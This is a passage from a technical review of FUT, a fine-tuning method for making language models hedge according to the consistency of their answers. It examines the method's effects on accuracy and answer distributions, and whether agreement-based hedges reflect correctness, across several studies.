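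Liu and colleagues also tested three commercial models with the system prompt that asks for precise hedging. Averaged over the ten tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 on cMFG*, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. The 8-billion-parameter models tuned with FUT scored 0.66 and 0.67, in the same range as these much larger systems.

On cMFG, the commercial models scored only 0.51 to 0.59, close to the score of a model that never hedges. Their higher cMFG* scores may largely reflect a narrower range of confidence. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence ranged from 0.4 to 1, for example, it could have scored 0.70 without hedging. On PopQA, where obscure subjects make inconsistent answers more likely, Gemini's cMFG* was 0.62 and GPT-5's was 0.50, compared with 0.69 for Llama with FUT and 0.57 for Qwen with FUT.

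## Effects on accuracy

If FUT changes only how sure a model sounds, the tuned model should get as many questions right as before. Eikema and colleagues checked this for one of their three models, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and found small losses on every question set. In the 2026 rerun by Liu and colleagues, two of the four models lost no accuracy and the other two lost 17 percentage points each.

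### The original results

The table shows the share of correct answers on the three sets of 932 questions that Eikema and colleagues used.

| OLMo 2 13B | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, plain prompt | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Untuned, prompt asking for hedges | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| FUT, interweaving | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| FUT, postfixing | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

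Both tuned versions are less accurate than the untuned model with the plain prompt on all three sets. Eikema and colleagues report losses of 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, though the smallest in their table is 0.4. The interweaving version answered 16 fewer questions correctly on PopQA, 31 fewer on Natural Questions and 4 fewer on TriviaQA. For the postfixing version, the drops were 5, 34 and 11.

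Losses of four or five questions could easily be due to chance, but the two losses on Natural Questions are harder to attribute to it. Eikema and colleagues report no significance tests, so the calculations here use their published percentages. Both models answered the same questions, so whether a loss is significant depends on how many answers switched between right and wrong. Interweaving's net loss of 31 could mean that 31 right answers became wrong and none improved, or that 231 became wrong and 200 improved. By the usual 5% standard, this loss is significant if fewer than about 250 of the 932 answers switched. For that many to switch, about a third of the model's 417 right answers would have had to become wrong. That seems like a lot for a method that barely changes the answers, so the loss is probably real.

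The untuned model scored higher in all six comparisons. This is also evidence that tuning lowers accuracy, but it is weaker than it seems. If the three models were equally good and only luck separated them, the untuned one would score highest on all three sets about once in 27 tries. The chance would be one in 64 if the six comparisons were independent, but each untuned score appears in two of them. Each tuned version also seems to come from a single training run, and one unlucky run could lower a model's scores on all three sets.

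Of all 2,796 questions, the untuned model got 1,253 right, the interweaving version 1,202 and the postfixing version 1,203. Both methods lowered accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, which means about 4% fewer correct answers. On PopQA, interweaving answered 11 fewer questions correctly than postfixing, as would be expected if putting the hedge first sometimes changes the name that greedy decoding picks. But the difference is small, and it disappears on Natural Questions.

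For most uses, an accuracy loss of this size would be acceptable in exchange for hedges that track the model's confidence. However, the loss was measured on only one model.

### What counts as a correct answer

Exact matching, the traditional way to score short answers, would mark nearly every hedged reply wrong, because "It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director of *Anything Else*" does not exactly match the reference answer "Woody Allen". Eikema and colleagues instead count a reply as correct if it contains a reference answer.

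This lenient match ignores the hedge, so "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*" counts as correct, although it would leave a reader believing something false. Ignoring the hedge is right for testing whether FUT changed the names a model gives, but it overstates how often users get the right answer.

The lenient match overstates accuracy by an amount that depends on how many correct names come with a hedge that sounds like a denial, which Eikema and colleagues don't report. According to their hedge counts, the interweaving model used "likely" or something stronger in about 175 of its PopQA answers, but the lenient match counted 204 answers as correct. So even if all of those 175 were right, at least 29 correct answers had "possible" or a weaker hedge. Another 681 answers had one of the four hedges from "somewhat doubtful" down to "impossible". If 5% of those contained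 the right name, 34 correct answers would read as doubts or denials, and the model would have pointed readers to the right answer on about 18% of questions, not 22%.

The untuned model rarely hedges under the plain prompt, so it almost never steers readers away from correct names. Scoring answers as a reader would understand them would therefore increase FUT's accuracy loss on PopQA. However, FUT's hedges would also steer readers away from many wrong names, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure.

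Lenient matching also favours long answers, because a longer reply has more chances to contain the reference answer. This may be why the untuned model did best when asked to hedge, since that prompt also asked for a "full answer" while the plain prompt asked for a brief one. Longer replies seem a more plausible reason than the request to hedge for the model's 30 extra correct answers on Natural Questions. If so, a change in style alone can move this score by 3 points, about as much as FUT's largest losses.

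The reference answers may explain why accuracy fell most on Natural Questions. For TriviaQA, Eikema and colleagues accepted the standard answer and its listed aliases, but for Natural Questions they kept only the first answer string. A tuned model that wrote "12 May" where the reference had "May 12" would lose a point without having changed its answer. Training on thousands of PopQA replies, most of which consist of a single name in a short sentence, could easily cause such changes in wording. Marking by hand both the 31 to 34 questions that the tuned model lost and those it gained would settle whether wording explains the drop.

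Accuracy is a weak test of FUT's main aim, which is to leave the model's underlying answers unchanged. The untuned model gets 76% of PopQA questions wrong, and tuning could replace all of those wrong answers with different wrong answers without changing the score.

### The rerun's accuracy results

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on the same ten tasks they used for faithfulness, with 1,000 questions from each. They also tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, which are not included in the faithfulness results above. The table gives the average share of questions answered correctly across the ten tasks.

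| Model | Original | With a hedging prompt | With FUT | With Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

With 10,000 questions per model, sampling error is under one percentage point, so the drops for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B can't be due to chance. But FUT doesn't always lower accuracy, since Llama's and Qwen3-4B's were unchanged to two decimal places.

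Llama's result is encouraging because the rerun sampled answers at temperature 1. Under unbiased sampling, expected accuracy on a question is the total probability of the correct answers, which FUT is meant to preserve. Accuracy under greedy decoding can change even when the answer distribution doesn't.

The results in the last column can't be fairly compared with FUT's, because Liu and colleagues' method rewards a model for correct answers during training. That reward can raise accuracy directly, whereas FUT uses no answer key. When they removed the reward in an early experiment with Llama, accuracy fell from 0.39 to 0.27.

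### Why two of the Qwen models lost so much

One possible cause is the scoring. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to check whether each reply contained text equivalent to a reference answer. The model was given the reply and the reference but not the question, and its instructions didn't mention hedges. If the reference was Roger Michell, the model might well have marked "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed it" as wrong. Eikema and colleagues needed explicit instructions to stop GPT-5 from making a similar mistake in their faithfulness tests.

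It is unclear how to mark hedged answers on yes-or-no tasks. One of the ten tasks asks whether a given response contains a hallucination (a made-up claim). Suppose the correct answer is no and the tuned model replies that a hallucination is "unlikely". A reader would take that as a no, but FUT's definition removes the hedge, which leaves a yes.

Misjudged hedges alone don't explain the pattern. Llama had the lowest accuracy of the four models, so it presumably had plenty of uncertain answers to hedge, yet its score didn't change. Anyone with the saved replies could test the effect of misjudged hedges by removing the hedges and scoring the replies again, at least for tasks that ask for a name or a fact.

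The change of task may also have lowered accuracy. FUT trained the models on one-sentence answers to PopQA questions, but the rerun also tested them on competition mathematics and multiple-choice exams. A model that has learned to reply "It is likely that the answer is 12" may skip the working it used to write out, and get more problems wrong. The published averages don't show whether this happened, because Liu and colleagues give no accuracy for individual tasks after FUT. The averages do imply a broad loss of accuracy, since each task makes up only a tenth of the total and even a fall from 100% to zero on mathematics would lower the average by just 10 percentage points. If Qwen3-8B's accuracy didn't change on PopQA and SimpleQA, the two tasks most like its training data, it must have fallen by an average of 21 points on the other eight.

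The rerun's unfamiliar prompt probably explains only a little of the drop in accuracy. A similar hedging prompt lowered each untuned model's accuracy by 3 or 4 points in the table. The prompt could affect a tuned model more, and rerunning the FUT models with their original prompt would show the size of the effect.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on its own answers can evidently make it less accurate, or at least lower its score, even without hedging. Elsewhere in the rerun, the preliminary training for Liu and colleagues' own method used each model's own answers, with numerical confidence scores instead of added hedges, and covered all ten test tasks. Qwen3-8B's accuracy still fell from 0.55 to 0.45, while Llama's went from 0.31 to 0.30.

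The loss of accuracy may depend on whether a model can switch between reasoning at length and answering directly. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B can, and they lost 17 points in the rerun, which used them with reasoning off. Llama 3.1 and the later version of Qwen3-4B used in the rerun only answer directly, and they lost nothing. Perhaps fine-tuning disturbed how the first two models respond with reasoning off, for example because the training text lacked the markers that normally signal a direct answer. Four models are too few to establish this, and another kind of training, ordinary reinforcement learning, did lower Qwen3-4B's accuracy, from 0.57 to 0.41. Running FUT on the later, direct-answer versions of other Qwen models would be an easy test.

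Training settings could also have contributed. Liu and colleagues followed the original search over four learning rates, the highest being ten times the largest rate that Eikema and colleagues ended up using. Liu and colleagues don't report which rate they chose for each model. If they used a high rate for the two models that lost accuracy, it could well have caused the loss.

The figures may contain errors. For Qwen3-8B trained with Liu and colleagues' method on randomly chosen examples, accuracy is 0.23 in one table and 0.53 in a fuller version of the same table. The 0.38 could be a similar error, although the matching drop in Qwen3-1.7B makes that less likely.

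The evidence that FUT damages Qwen models is inconclusive. Still, anyone who applies FUT to a new model should measure accuracy on the tasks they care about, since good results on OLMo 2 and Llama don't guarantee good results on other models.

### Training on wrong answers

FUT's training data contain many wrong answers. OLMo 2 13B gets fewer than a quarter of PopQA questions right, so most of the names it learns to hedge are wrong. In principle, training on thousands of false statements shouldn't make the model less accurate here, because each wrong name appears only as often as the model already gives it. An experiment without the wrong answers would help test this.

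Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, reports a similar experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, though it isn't a test of FUT. The model learned to state a percentage rather than a hedge. To set the percentages, Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions at a temperature of 0.7, counted how many were correct according to an answer key, and mapped the count to a confidence between 5% and 95%. Each training example paired that percentage with the model's most frequent answer, whereas FUT trains on all ten answers, including rare ones.

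Cacioli published the plan in advance, including a rule for when to stop. The plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which the most frequent answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model falsehoods. Cacioli evaluated the model's confidence using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The fine-tuning failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6% on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions.

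The model failed to learn confidence because keeping only the questions with a correct answer removed most of the low-confidence examples. Gemma got all ten samples right on 963 of the 2,000 questions and all ten wrong on 729, with few in between. At least 87% of the remaining training examples therefore had a stated confidence of 95%, and the model learned to say 95% nearly every time. The same would happen to FUT if someone used an answer key to remove wrong answers from its training data, since most of its low-confidence hedges are attached to those answers.

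After seeing this result, Cacioli put the other 893 questions back, wrong answers included, and trained again. AUROC rose to 0.774. The model's confidence was nearly all or nothing, but it was informative. Of the 498 answers given 95% confidence, 77.1% were right, compared with 22.3% of the 494 given 5%. The result rests on one model and one training run, and Cacioli treats it as exploratory because this version was not part of the original plan.

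To check that the model had learned more than a format, Cacioli trained a control on the same answers with the percentages shuffled among the questions. Its AUROC was 0.501, no better than guessing. The original model did better because its training data matched each percentage to its question.

The second version's accuracy was 49.7%, which is 7.5 points below the untuned model's and almost the same as the first version's. Training on correct answers had already lowered accuracy, and adding 893 wrong answers did not measurably lower it further. This supports the reasoning behind FUT, but the second version also trained on almost twice as many examples, which could have offset some damage.

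The 7.5-point loss remains unexplained. It is about four times FUT's average loss on OLMo 2, and it happened even though the model already favoured every answer it was trained on. Cacioli's learning rate was 20 times the highest one chosen for FUT, but the training adjusted only a small set of added weights, a technique that normally uses higher rates. Cacioli doesn't report the shuffled control's accuracy on TriviaQA, which could have narrowed down the cause. If the control also lost 7.5 points, the cause would be the training process or the answers, and if it didn't, the cause would be the confidence labels.

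On MMLU, which was not used in training, accuracy rose instead, from 54.2% to 77.4%. A model is unlikely to have learned that much about exam subjects from 2,000 trivia answers it had produced itself. Cacioli offers several explanations, one of which is that the tuned model wrote its answers in a format that drew out more of its knowledge. The scoring is also suspect, because the percentages fit only if they exclude replies from which the scoring program couldn't extract an answer. The tuned model had 28 such replies out of 498, and counting them as wrong would lower its score to about 73%. The shuffled control had 432, so its reported accuracy of 56.1% comes from just 66 replies and is very weak evidence about whether the confidence labels caused the gain.

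A swing of 23 points after light training on short answers makes the 17-point drops in the rerun look less like lost knowledge. Concluding that FUT made Qwen3-8B forget anything would first require reading a few hundred of its replies and counting how many contain a recognisable answer. Some of the rerun's printed examples from Llama with FUT contain none, such as the reply that it is "quite likely" that the producer of the film *Compliance* "is unknown to me".

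## Effects on the distribution of answers

FUT is meant to preserve the model's whole distribution of answers, but accuracy is a poor test of whether it does. Suppose the right answer to the Big Bird question is Oscar. If tuning swaps the shares of Elmo and Grover, accuracy stays the same, but greedy decoding now returns Grover instead of Elmo.

Probabilities can also change without changing the most common answer. If the probability of "Elmo" rises from 0.5 to 0.9, greedy decoding still returns "Elmo", but the model has become much more consistent and "possible" is no longer the right hedge. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) similarly criticizes checks that rely on greedy decoding, because they compare only the most probable tokens.

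A change in accuracy puts a lower limit on how far the answers shifted, because the total probability of the correct answers can't change by more than the TVD. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 17 percentage points in the 2026 rerun, so if the scoring was right, its average TVD was at least 0.17. Llama's accuracy didn't change, so its answers could have shifted a little or a lot.

### Comparing two sets of samples

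Eikema and colleagues therefore tested the distribution directly. For each PopQA question, they sampled 20 responses under each of two conditions, such as the original model and the interweaving version. They pooled the 40 responses and used a language model to group them by meaning. They compared each response in turn with a randomly chosen member of an existing group. If the model classified the two as equivalent, the response joined that group. A response that matched no group started a new one.

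The instructions tell the language model to ignore hedges, so "I doubt she married Bill Clinton" counts as the same answer as "Bill Clinton". They also treat "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" as different answers to a question about Barack Obama's birthplace. The rule FUT uses for confidence is less strict and counts those two answers as agreeing. If a tuned model only gave less detail than before, the test would record a shift even though the model's confidence hadn't changed.

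The share of responses in each group gives a distribution for each condition, and the TVD measures how far apart the two are. For example, the Big Bird question might produce these counts:

| Answer | Original model | Tuned model | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmo | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.10 |
| Grover | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.05 |
| Oscar | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 |
| Bert | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.05 |

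The differences add up to 0.20, so the TVD is half of that, or 0.10. Two of the tuned model's 20 responses would have to change for the two sets to match.

### What the comparisons found

Eikema and colleagues made four comparisons using the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They compared answers sampled from the original model under the plain prompt with a second set sampled the same way, with answers from the same model under the prompt that asks for hedges, and with answers from each of the two FUT versions. The first comparison is an essential control because two sets of samples differ by chance even when the model and prompt are the same.

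In the paper's results, FUT shifted the distribution of answers little. For each question, the differences between the total variation distances of the various comparisons were also calculated, and these centred close to zero. Postfixing shifted the answers less than changing the prompt did. The paper plots these results and describes them in words, but gives no averages in the text.

That last result is reassuring, but the prompt is an easy standard to meet. Under greedy decoding, the original model names Bruce Beresford as the director of *Two of Us* with the plain prompt and John Henderson with the hedging prompt. The hedging prompt also encourages longer answers, and any extra detail can count as a different meaning. Some of the shift attributed to the prompt may therefore be a change in how much detail the answers give, which would make postfixing look better by comparison.

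Eikema and colleagues don't claim that interweaving also shifted answers less than the prompt did. If it didn't, interweaving gives FUT more faithful hedges than postfixing does but also changes the answers more. That would make sense, since only postfixing leaves the model's own sentence intact.

### How small a shift the test could detect

Twenty samples give a rough picture of a distribution, and the picture gets rougher as the answers become more varied. The table shows the average TVD that two sets of 20 samples would produce if a model's answers were all equally likely. The middle column assumes that nothing has changed. The last column assumes that tuning has moved a tenth of the probability to one answer from one or two others, a true TVD of 0.10. (These are approximate calculations that assume perfect grouping, not experimental results.)

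| Equally likely answers | Average TVD with no change | Average TVD with a true shift of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

A true shift of 0.10 on every question would raise the average TVD by only 0.02 or 0.03, so a plot of differences between comparisons would still look centred close to zero. The plot therefore makes a large general shift unlikely but doesn't rule out one of 0.10.

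The problem is worst on low-confidence questions, where hedges matter most. About half of the tuned model's PopQA replies contain the hedge "impossible" or "almost impossible", which FUT uses when confidence is at most 0.2. If those hedges are accurate and the greedy answer is the most common one, no answer to these questions has a probability above about 0.2. Two sets of samples from an unchanged model would then differ by at least 0.25 on average.

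In the extreme case, where a model spreads its answers evenly over a thousand names, the test could hardly distinguish a complete change from none. Two sets of 20 samples would have almost no names in common even if tuning changed nothing, and their average TVD would be 0.98. If tuning replaced all thousand names with a thousand others, the TVD would rise only to 1.

For less scattered answers, averaging over many questions removes much of the noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating an evaluation's *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest difference it could reliably detect with a given number of questions. If the test used all 932 held-out PopQA questions and each had two equally likely answers, then by a rough calculation, comparing the averages question by question would usually detect a rise of about 0.01 in TVD, which corresponds to a true shift of about 0.07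 on every question. So the samples Eikema and colleagues collected may be good enough to detect a modest overall shift, but only if someone reports the average differences with their margins of error.

### Errors in grouping the answers

The test also depends on sorting the responses correctly. To check this, Eikema and colleagues grouped the responses to ten questions by hand and compared the results with the automatic groups, using several standard measures of agreement. One of these, the *Rand index*, is the share of response pairs that both groupings put together or both keep apart. It averaged 0.96, which they take as support for the method's reliability.

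That figure is less impressive when a question gets mostly different names as answers, because nearly every pair of answers then belongs in separate groups, and two groupings will agree on most pairs by chance. The *adjusted Rand index* corrects for this, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for a perfect match. It averaged only 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across questions. Adjusted mutual information, which measures how well one grouping predicts the other after a similar correction, averaged 0.57.

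The automatic grouping was much less accurate than it appears from the Rand index of 0.96 alone. Forty responses form 780 pairs. If the human and automatic groupings each put 31 of those pairs together, a Rand index of 0.96 and an adjusted index of 0.48 would mean that only about half of the pairs put together by one were also put together by the other. This illustration is based on the published averages, and individual questions will differ. It also doesn't mean that half of the responses were in the wrong group, since moving a single response can change many pairs.

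Comparing each response with one random member of a group can also spread mistakes. Once a wrong name enters the Woody Allen group, the next response may be compared with that name instead of with Allen.

Splitting one answer into several groups raises the TVD, while merging different answers can hide a real shift. If these errors are equally common in every comparison, they mainly make the test less sensitive, because the comparison of the model with itself includes them too. They would bias the test if the language model made more errors when matching a hedged sentence with a plain one. The manual check can't show whether this happens, because it used only responses from the original model under its two prompts. It included none from a FUT model, and so didn't cover sentences such as "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed *Two of Us*", which are the most likely to cause errors.

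### Other models and other questions

The result covers one model and one dataset, and that dataset also supplied FUT's training questions. Eikema and colleagues don't report the test for Tülu 3 or the smaller OLMo 2, or for Natural Questions or TriviaQA. A test on Natural Questions would be especially informative because accuracy fell most there.

Fine-tuning can fit a distribution better on the training questions than on new ones. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to match the answers that 100 people gave to each question in the game show *Family Feud*. The average TVD between the model's answers and the human ones fell by 0.14, to 0.60, on the training questions, but by only 0.07, to 0.67, on new questions of the same kind. FUT should generalize to new questions more easily, since the model has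 to keep its existing distribution rather than learn a new one. Even so, a good result on PopQA is limited evidence about other kinds of question.

No later study appears to have repeated the test on a FUT model, but the rerun by Liu and colleagues contains an indirect sign of a shift. Their Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence, measured from repeated samples, and whether its answer was correct. If FUT had not changed the distribution of answers, this score would have stayed about the same. It fell from 0.33 to 0.29 for Llama, whose accuracy stayed at 0.31, and rose from 0.31 to 0.41 for Qwen3-8B. With ten thousand questions per model, chance is an unlikely cause. However, the model that compared the samples could have misclassified some hedges as contradictions, which would lower the measured confidence even if the answers were the same.

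*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) uses KL divergence to measure how far different ways of training models to say "I don't know" move their token probabilities from the original. Weighting the training examples by the model's knowledge moved the probabilities less than ordinary fine-tuning did. But the measure covers the full text, so it doesn't show how much the answers moved. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to state its confidence changed the weights about as much as training it to insert a marker of uncertainty during its reasoning, but largely preserved the model's internal representations. This suggests that the size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to its effects.

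*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracks how fine-tuning changes the quality of each output and the model's confidence in it, and how these changes together can damage calibration. FUT's hedges would likewise be out of date if tuning changed how consistently the model answers.

### A stronger test

FUT almost certainly changes the distribution of answers to some extent. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.000001, a tenth of the rate that FUT used for the larger OLMo 2. After one pass through the data, their statistical test could detect the change more than half the time, even when they had trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia text. Their test compares wording, so it may have picked up changes that don't affect meaning. For FUT, it is more useful to measure how much the answers change, and where, than to test whether they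 change at all.

The existing samples could provide a better answer. Gao and colleagues describe a *permutation test*, which for FUT could mean calculating the average TVD over all questions, then shuffling the labels "original" and "tuned" among the 40 responses to each question and calculating it again. Repeating the shuffle a thousand times would show how large the average TVD would be if the labels made no difference. This automatically allows for questions with scattered answers. A program would need to remove the hedges before grouping the responses, because otherwise failures to match hedged and plain sentences would look like a shift.

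A measure based on agreement would avoid the upward bias of TVD. It adds the probability that two responses from the original model give the same answer to the same probability for the tuned model, then subtracts twice the probability that one response from each model match. For a change from 50/30/20 to 40/40/20, this gives 0.38 + 0.36 − 0.72 = 0.02, which is the sum of the squared differences. If the two distributions are identical, the estimate averages zero even with few samples. Gao and colleagues use a more general form of this measure to compare texts.

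There is also a theoretical reason to prefer squared differences to TVD. Canonne and Sun (2022), in *Optimal Closeness Testing of Discrete Distributions Made (Complex) Simple*, study how many samples it takes to tell identical distributions from ones whose TVD exceeds a chosen threshold. But FUT is meant only to keep the answers nearly the same. According to *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2013), with *n* possible answers, the number of samples needed to tell identical distributions from clearly different ones grows as *n* to the power of 2/3. Telling nearly identical ones from clearly different ones takes a number that grows as *n*/log *n*, which is much larger when *n* is large. With squared differences, both tasks take about the same number. However, squared differences are barely affected by changes among rare answers. Replacing a thousand equally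 likely names with a thousand others would score only 0.002.

More samples are therefore still needed for the most uncertain questions. With 200 responses per condition instead of 20, the average TVD between two sets of responses from an unchanged model would fall from 0.13 to 0.04 for two equally likely answers, and from 0.51 to about 0.17 for twenty. Jo instead reduced the noise by sampling 100 responses to find the possible answers, then calculating each answer's probability from the model's token probabilities. Doing this for the interweaving version would require adding up each name's probability after every possible hedge.

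To test whether the hedges cause any shift in answers, a model trained with FUT could be compared with the same model fine-tuned on its own sampled answers without hedges. If the answers shifted just as much without hedges, the hedges would not be the cause. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control to measure how harmful training examples change a model's behaviour. Its main comparison is with the same model fine-tuned on an equal number of harmless examples, because fine-tuning can change behaviour whatever the content.

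The same work trains models on different, known shares of harmful examples while keeping the total number of examples fixed. A FUT experiment could similarly replace a known share of the names in the training data, say 5%, 10% or 20%, and check whether the measured shift rises accordingly. Without such a check, a small measured shift could mean either that the answers stayed the same or that the test wasn't sensitive enough.

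An evaluation should also split the results by the original model's confidence, since an average could hide a large shift on questions with a mixture of common and rare answers. Uneven balancing of the training data would distort these questions, and the direction of the shift matters as well as its size. One set of samples from the original model could identify the most common answer to each question, and fresh samples from both the original and fine-tuned models could show whether that answer had become more or less frequent. The original model needs fresh samples too because an answer that came top partly by luck will tend to appear less often the next time, even if the model hasn't changed.

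Finally, the test should cover more than one model and include questions unlike those in PopQA. Qwen3-8B would be a good model to start with, since its loss of accuracy is still unexplained.

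## What agreement-based hedges say about correctness

Suppose FUT worked perfectly, so that the tuned model still names Elmo in half of its replies and always adds "possible". A reader would probably infer about an even chance that Elmo did it, but that follows only if the answers a model gives half the time are true half the time. FUT doesn't ensure this, because it trains the model on its own answers, whether right or wrong. The hedges can therefore indicate correctness only as well as the model's consistency did before tuning.

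### The dispute over the target

Eikema and colleagues defend agreement partly because it requires only a set of questions and the model itself, not correct answers. They also object in principle to training hedges towards correctness. Calibration compares hedges with error rates over a whole dataset, so a model can look calibrated even when its hedge on a particular answer barely reflects the probability it gives that answer. Training towards correctness also adds new knowledge about the task and may overwrite what the model had learned before. In their view, knowledge should come from elsewhere, such as further pretraining or document retrieval, and fine-tuning for hedges should only make the result visible.

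A method that trains for correctness can give each answer its own hedge, even though researchers have to check calibration over groups of answers because a single answer is either right or wrong. The objection about whole datasets is therefore weaker than it looks. It applies to Lin and colleagues' arithmetic labels, which were the same for every problem of a given type, but not to most later methods. Agreement also has a weakness, and Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that FUT doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong.

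The argument for tying hedges to correctness is that readers want to know whether an answer is right. Chaudhry and colleagues describe a mock exchange in which a model gives a wrong answer. The user believes it when it is stated without a hedge, but consults other sources when it is hedged. The hedge is useful because the answer is wrong, and the error may not show up as disagreement between samples.

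In their 2026 position paper, Yona and colleagues compare a trustworthy model to a doctor whom patients trust because they separate firm diagnoses from hypotheses, not because they know everything. But patients also expect firm diagnoses to be right most of the time. If a doctor gave the same wrong diagnosis at every visit with complete confidence, that confidence would perfectly match the consistency of the diagnoses, so the doctor would be faithful in this sense. Patients would still soon stop trusting the doctor.

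### When agreement matches accuracy

The choice of target matters less if a model's most consistent answers are also its most accurate. Yona and colleagues found some sign of this in their 2024 tests, where the more accurate models generally gave more consistent answers. But for hedges based on agreement to reflect accuracy, a single model's more consistent answers must also be more accurate, and the level of agreement must match the level of accuracy.

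Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They call a model *semantically calibrated* if, for example, the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where it has a 70% share. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia (TriviaQA), harder factual questions (SimpleQA) and two sets of mathematics problems.

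Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated in nearly all of the tests that asked for a word or a sentence. Size made little difference, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

The proposed explanation is that a poorly calibrated model could reduce its loss with an easy adjustment. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 on all of those questions would cut the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining makes any adjustment that is easy to learn, which is plausible, but they have only partial theoretical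 support for it.

To make the adjustment, a model must be able to predict the distribution of its answers before it writes the first word. This is feasible for a question like the capital of France, but much harder when the model works through a problem in writing and reaches an answer only at the end. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-on modules to predict a model's spread of final answers from the question alone. Among 15 combinations of model size and response style on grade-school mathematics, the ones where the module succeeded were also the well-calibrated ones.

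Written reasoning broke calibration, and it unexpectedly made base models underconfident on the grade-school problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share was well below 100%, so FUT would attach "likely" to answers that were nearly certain to be correct. Models further trained as assistants were also underconfident on these problems when they reasoned in writing, but overconfident on the harder competition problems.

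Further training often breaks calibration even for short answers, typically by making the model too consistent. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than one that was also trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The loss in supervised fine-tuning still rewards accurate probabilities, but a loss based on preferences does not necessarily do so.

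This is fairly encouraging for the original FUT experiments, whose models had undergone only supervised fine-tuning. The published hedge counts allow a rough check. If each hedge stands for the midpoint of its range in FUT's table, the interweaving version of OLMo 2 13B expressed an average confidence of about 0.29 on PopQA, and 22% of its answers were correct. For the postfixing version, average confidence was about 0.35 and 23% of answers were correct. As estimates of correctness, the hedges were too confident by 7 to 12 percentage points on average. Individual hedges could be further off in either direction, and Eikema and colleagues don't report accuracy for each one. The saved replies would be enough to count how many of the "very likely" answers were right.

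Agreement predicts correctness less well in finished assistants, such as the Llama and Qwen models in the 2026 rerun by Liu and colleagues. Before FUT, agreement between samples had a Brier score of 0.33 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.31 for Qwen3-8B as a prediction of correctness, where lower is better. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy, would have scored about 0.21 and 0.25. The level of agreement in these models was therefore a very poor estimate of the chance that an answer was right, though it may still have ranked the answers usefully. The way Liu and colleagues measured agreement may also have inflated it, since a vague reply doesn't contradict other replies.

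Semantic calibration also concerns only the most common answer, whereas FUT hedges every answer the model might give. If Elmo has a share of 0.5 and Grover 0.3, the result applies to Elmo but doesn't show whether answers like Grover are right 30% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that calibration for every answer at once is too strong to expect in general. The gap matters most for unbiased sampling, which often returns an answer other than the most common one.

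They also expect exceptions where the questions differ from the model's training data. Their example is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where a model's consistent answers are most likely to be wrong. They didn't test on it, but Chaudhry and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 1.0 models were poorly calibrated on it when judging their own answers.

### Training the hedge to track correctness

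Chaudhry and colleagues ask the model about each answer directly instead of making repeated comparisons. They sample four answers to each question, then show the model the question with one proposed answer and ask whether that answer is true or false. The confidence is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". Up to this point, the method does not use the correct answers.

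The next step relates the scores to correctness. Using a separate set of 2,000 TriviaQA questions with known answers, the researchers fit an *isotonic regression*, a step-shaped curve that never falls as the raw score rises. It maps each raw score to the share of answers at that score that were right. They convert the corrected scores into phrases with a table from a survey of how people interpret probability words, where "unlikely", for instance, covers 18% to 39%. They then add the phrases to the answers and fine-tune the model on the result. They used small and medium Gemini 1.0 models, and the TriviaQA training sets held between about 7,600 and 12,600 examples.

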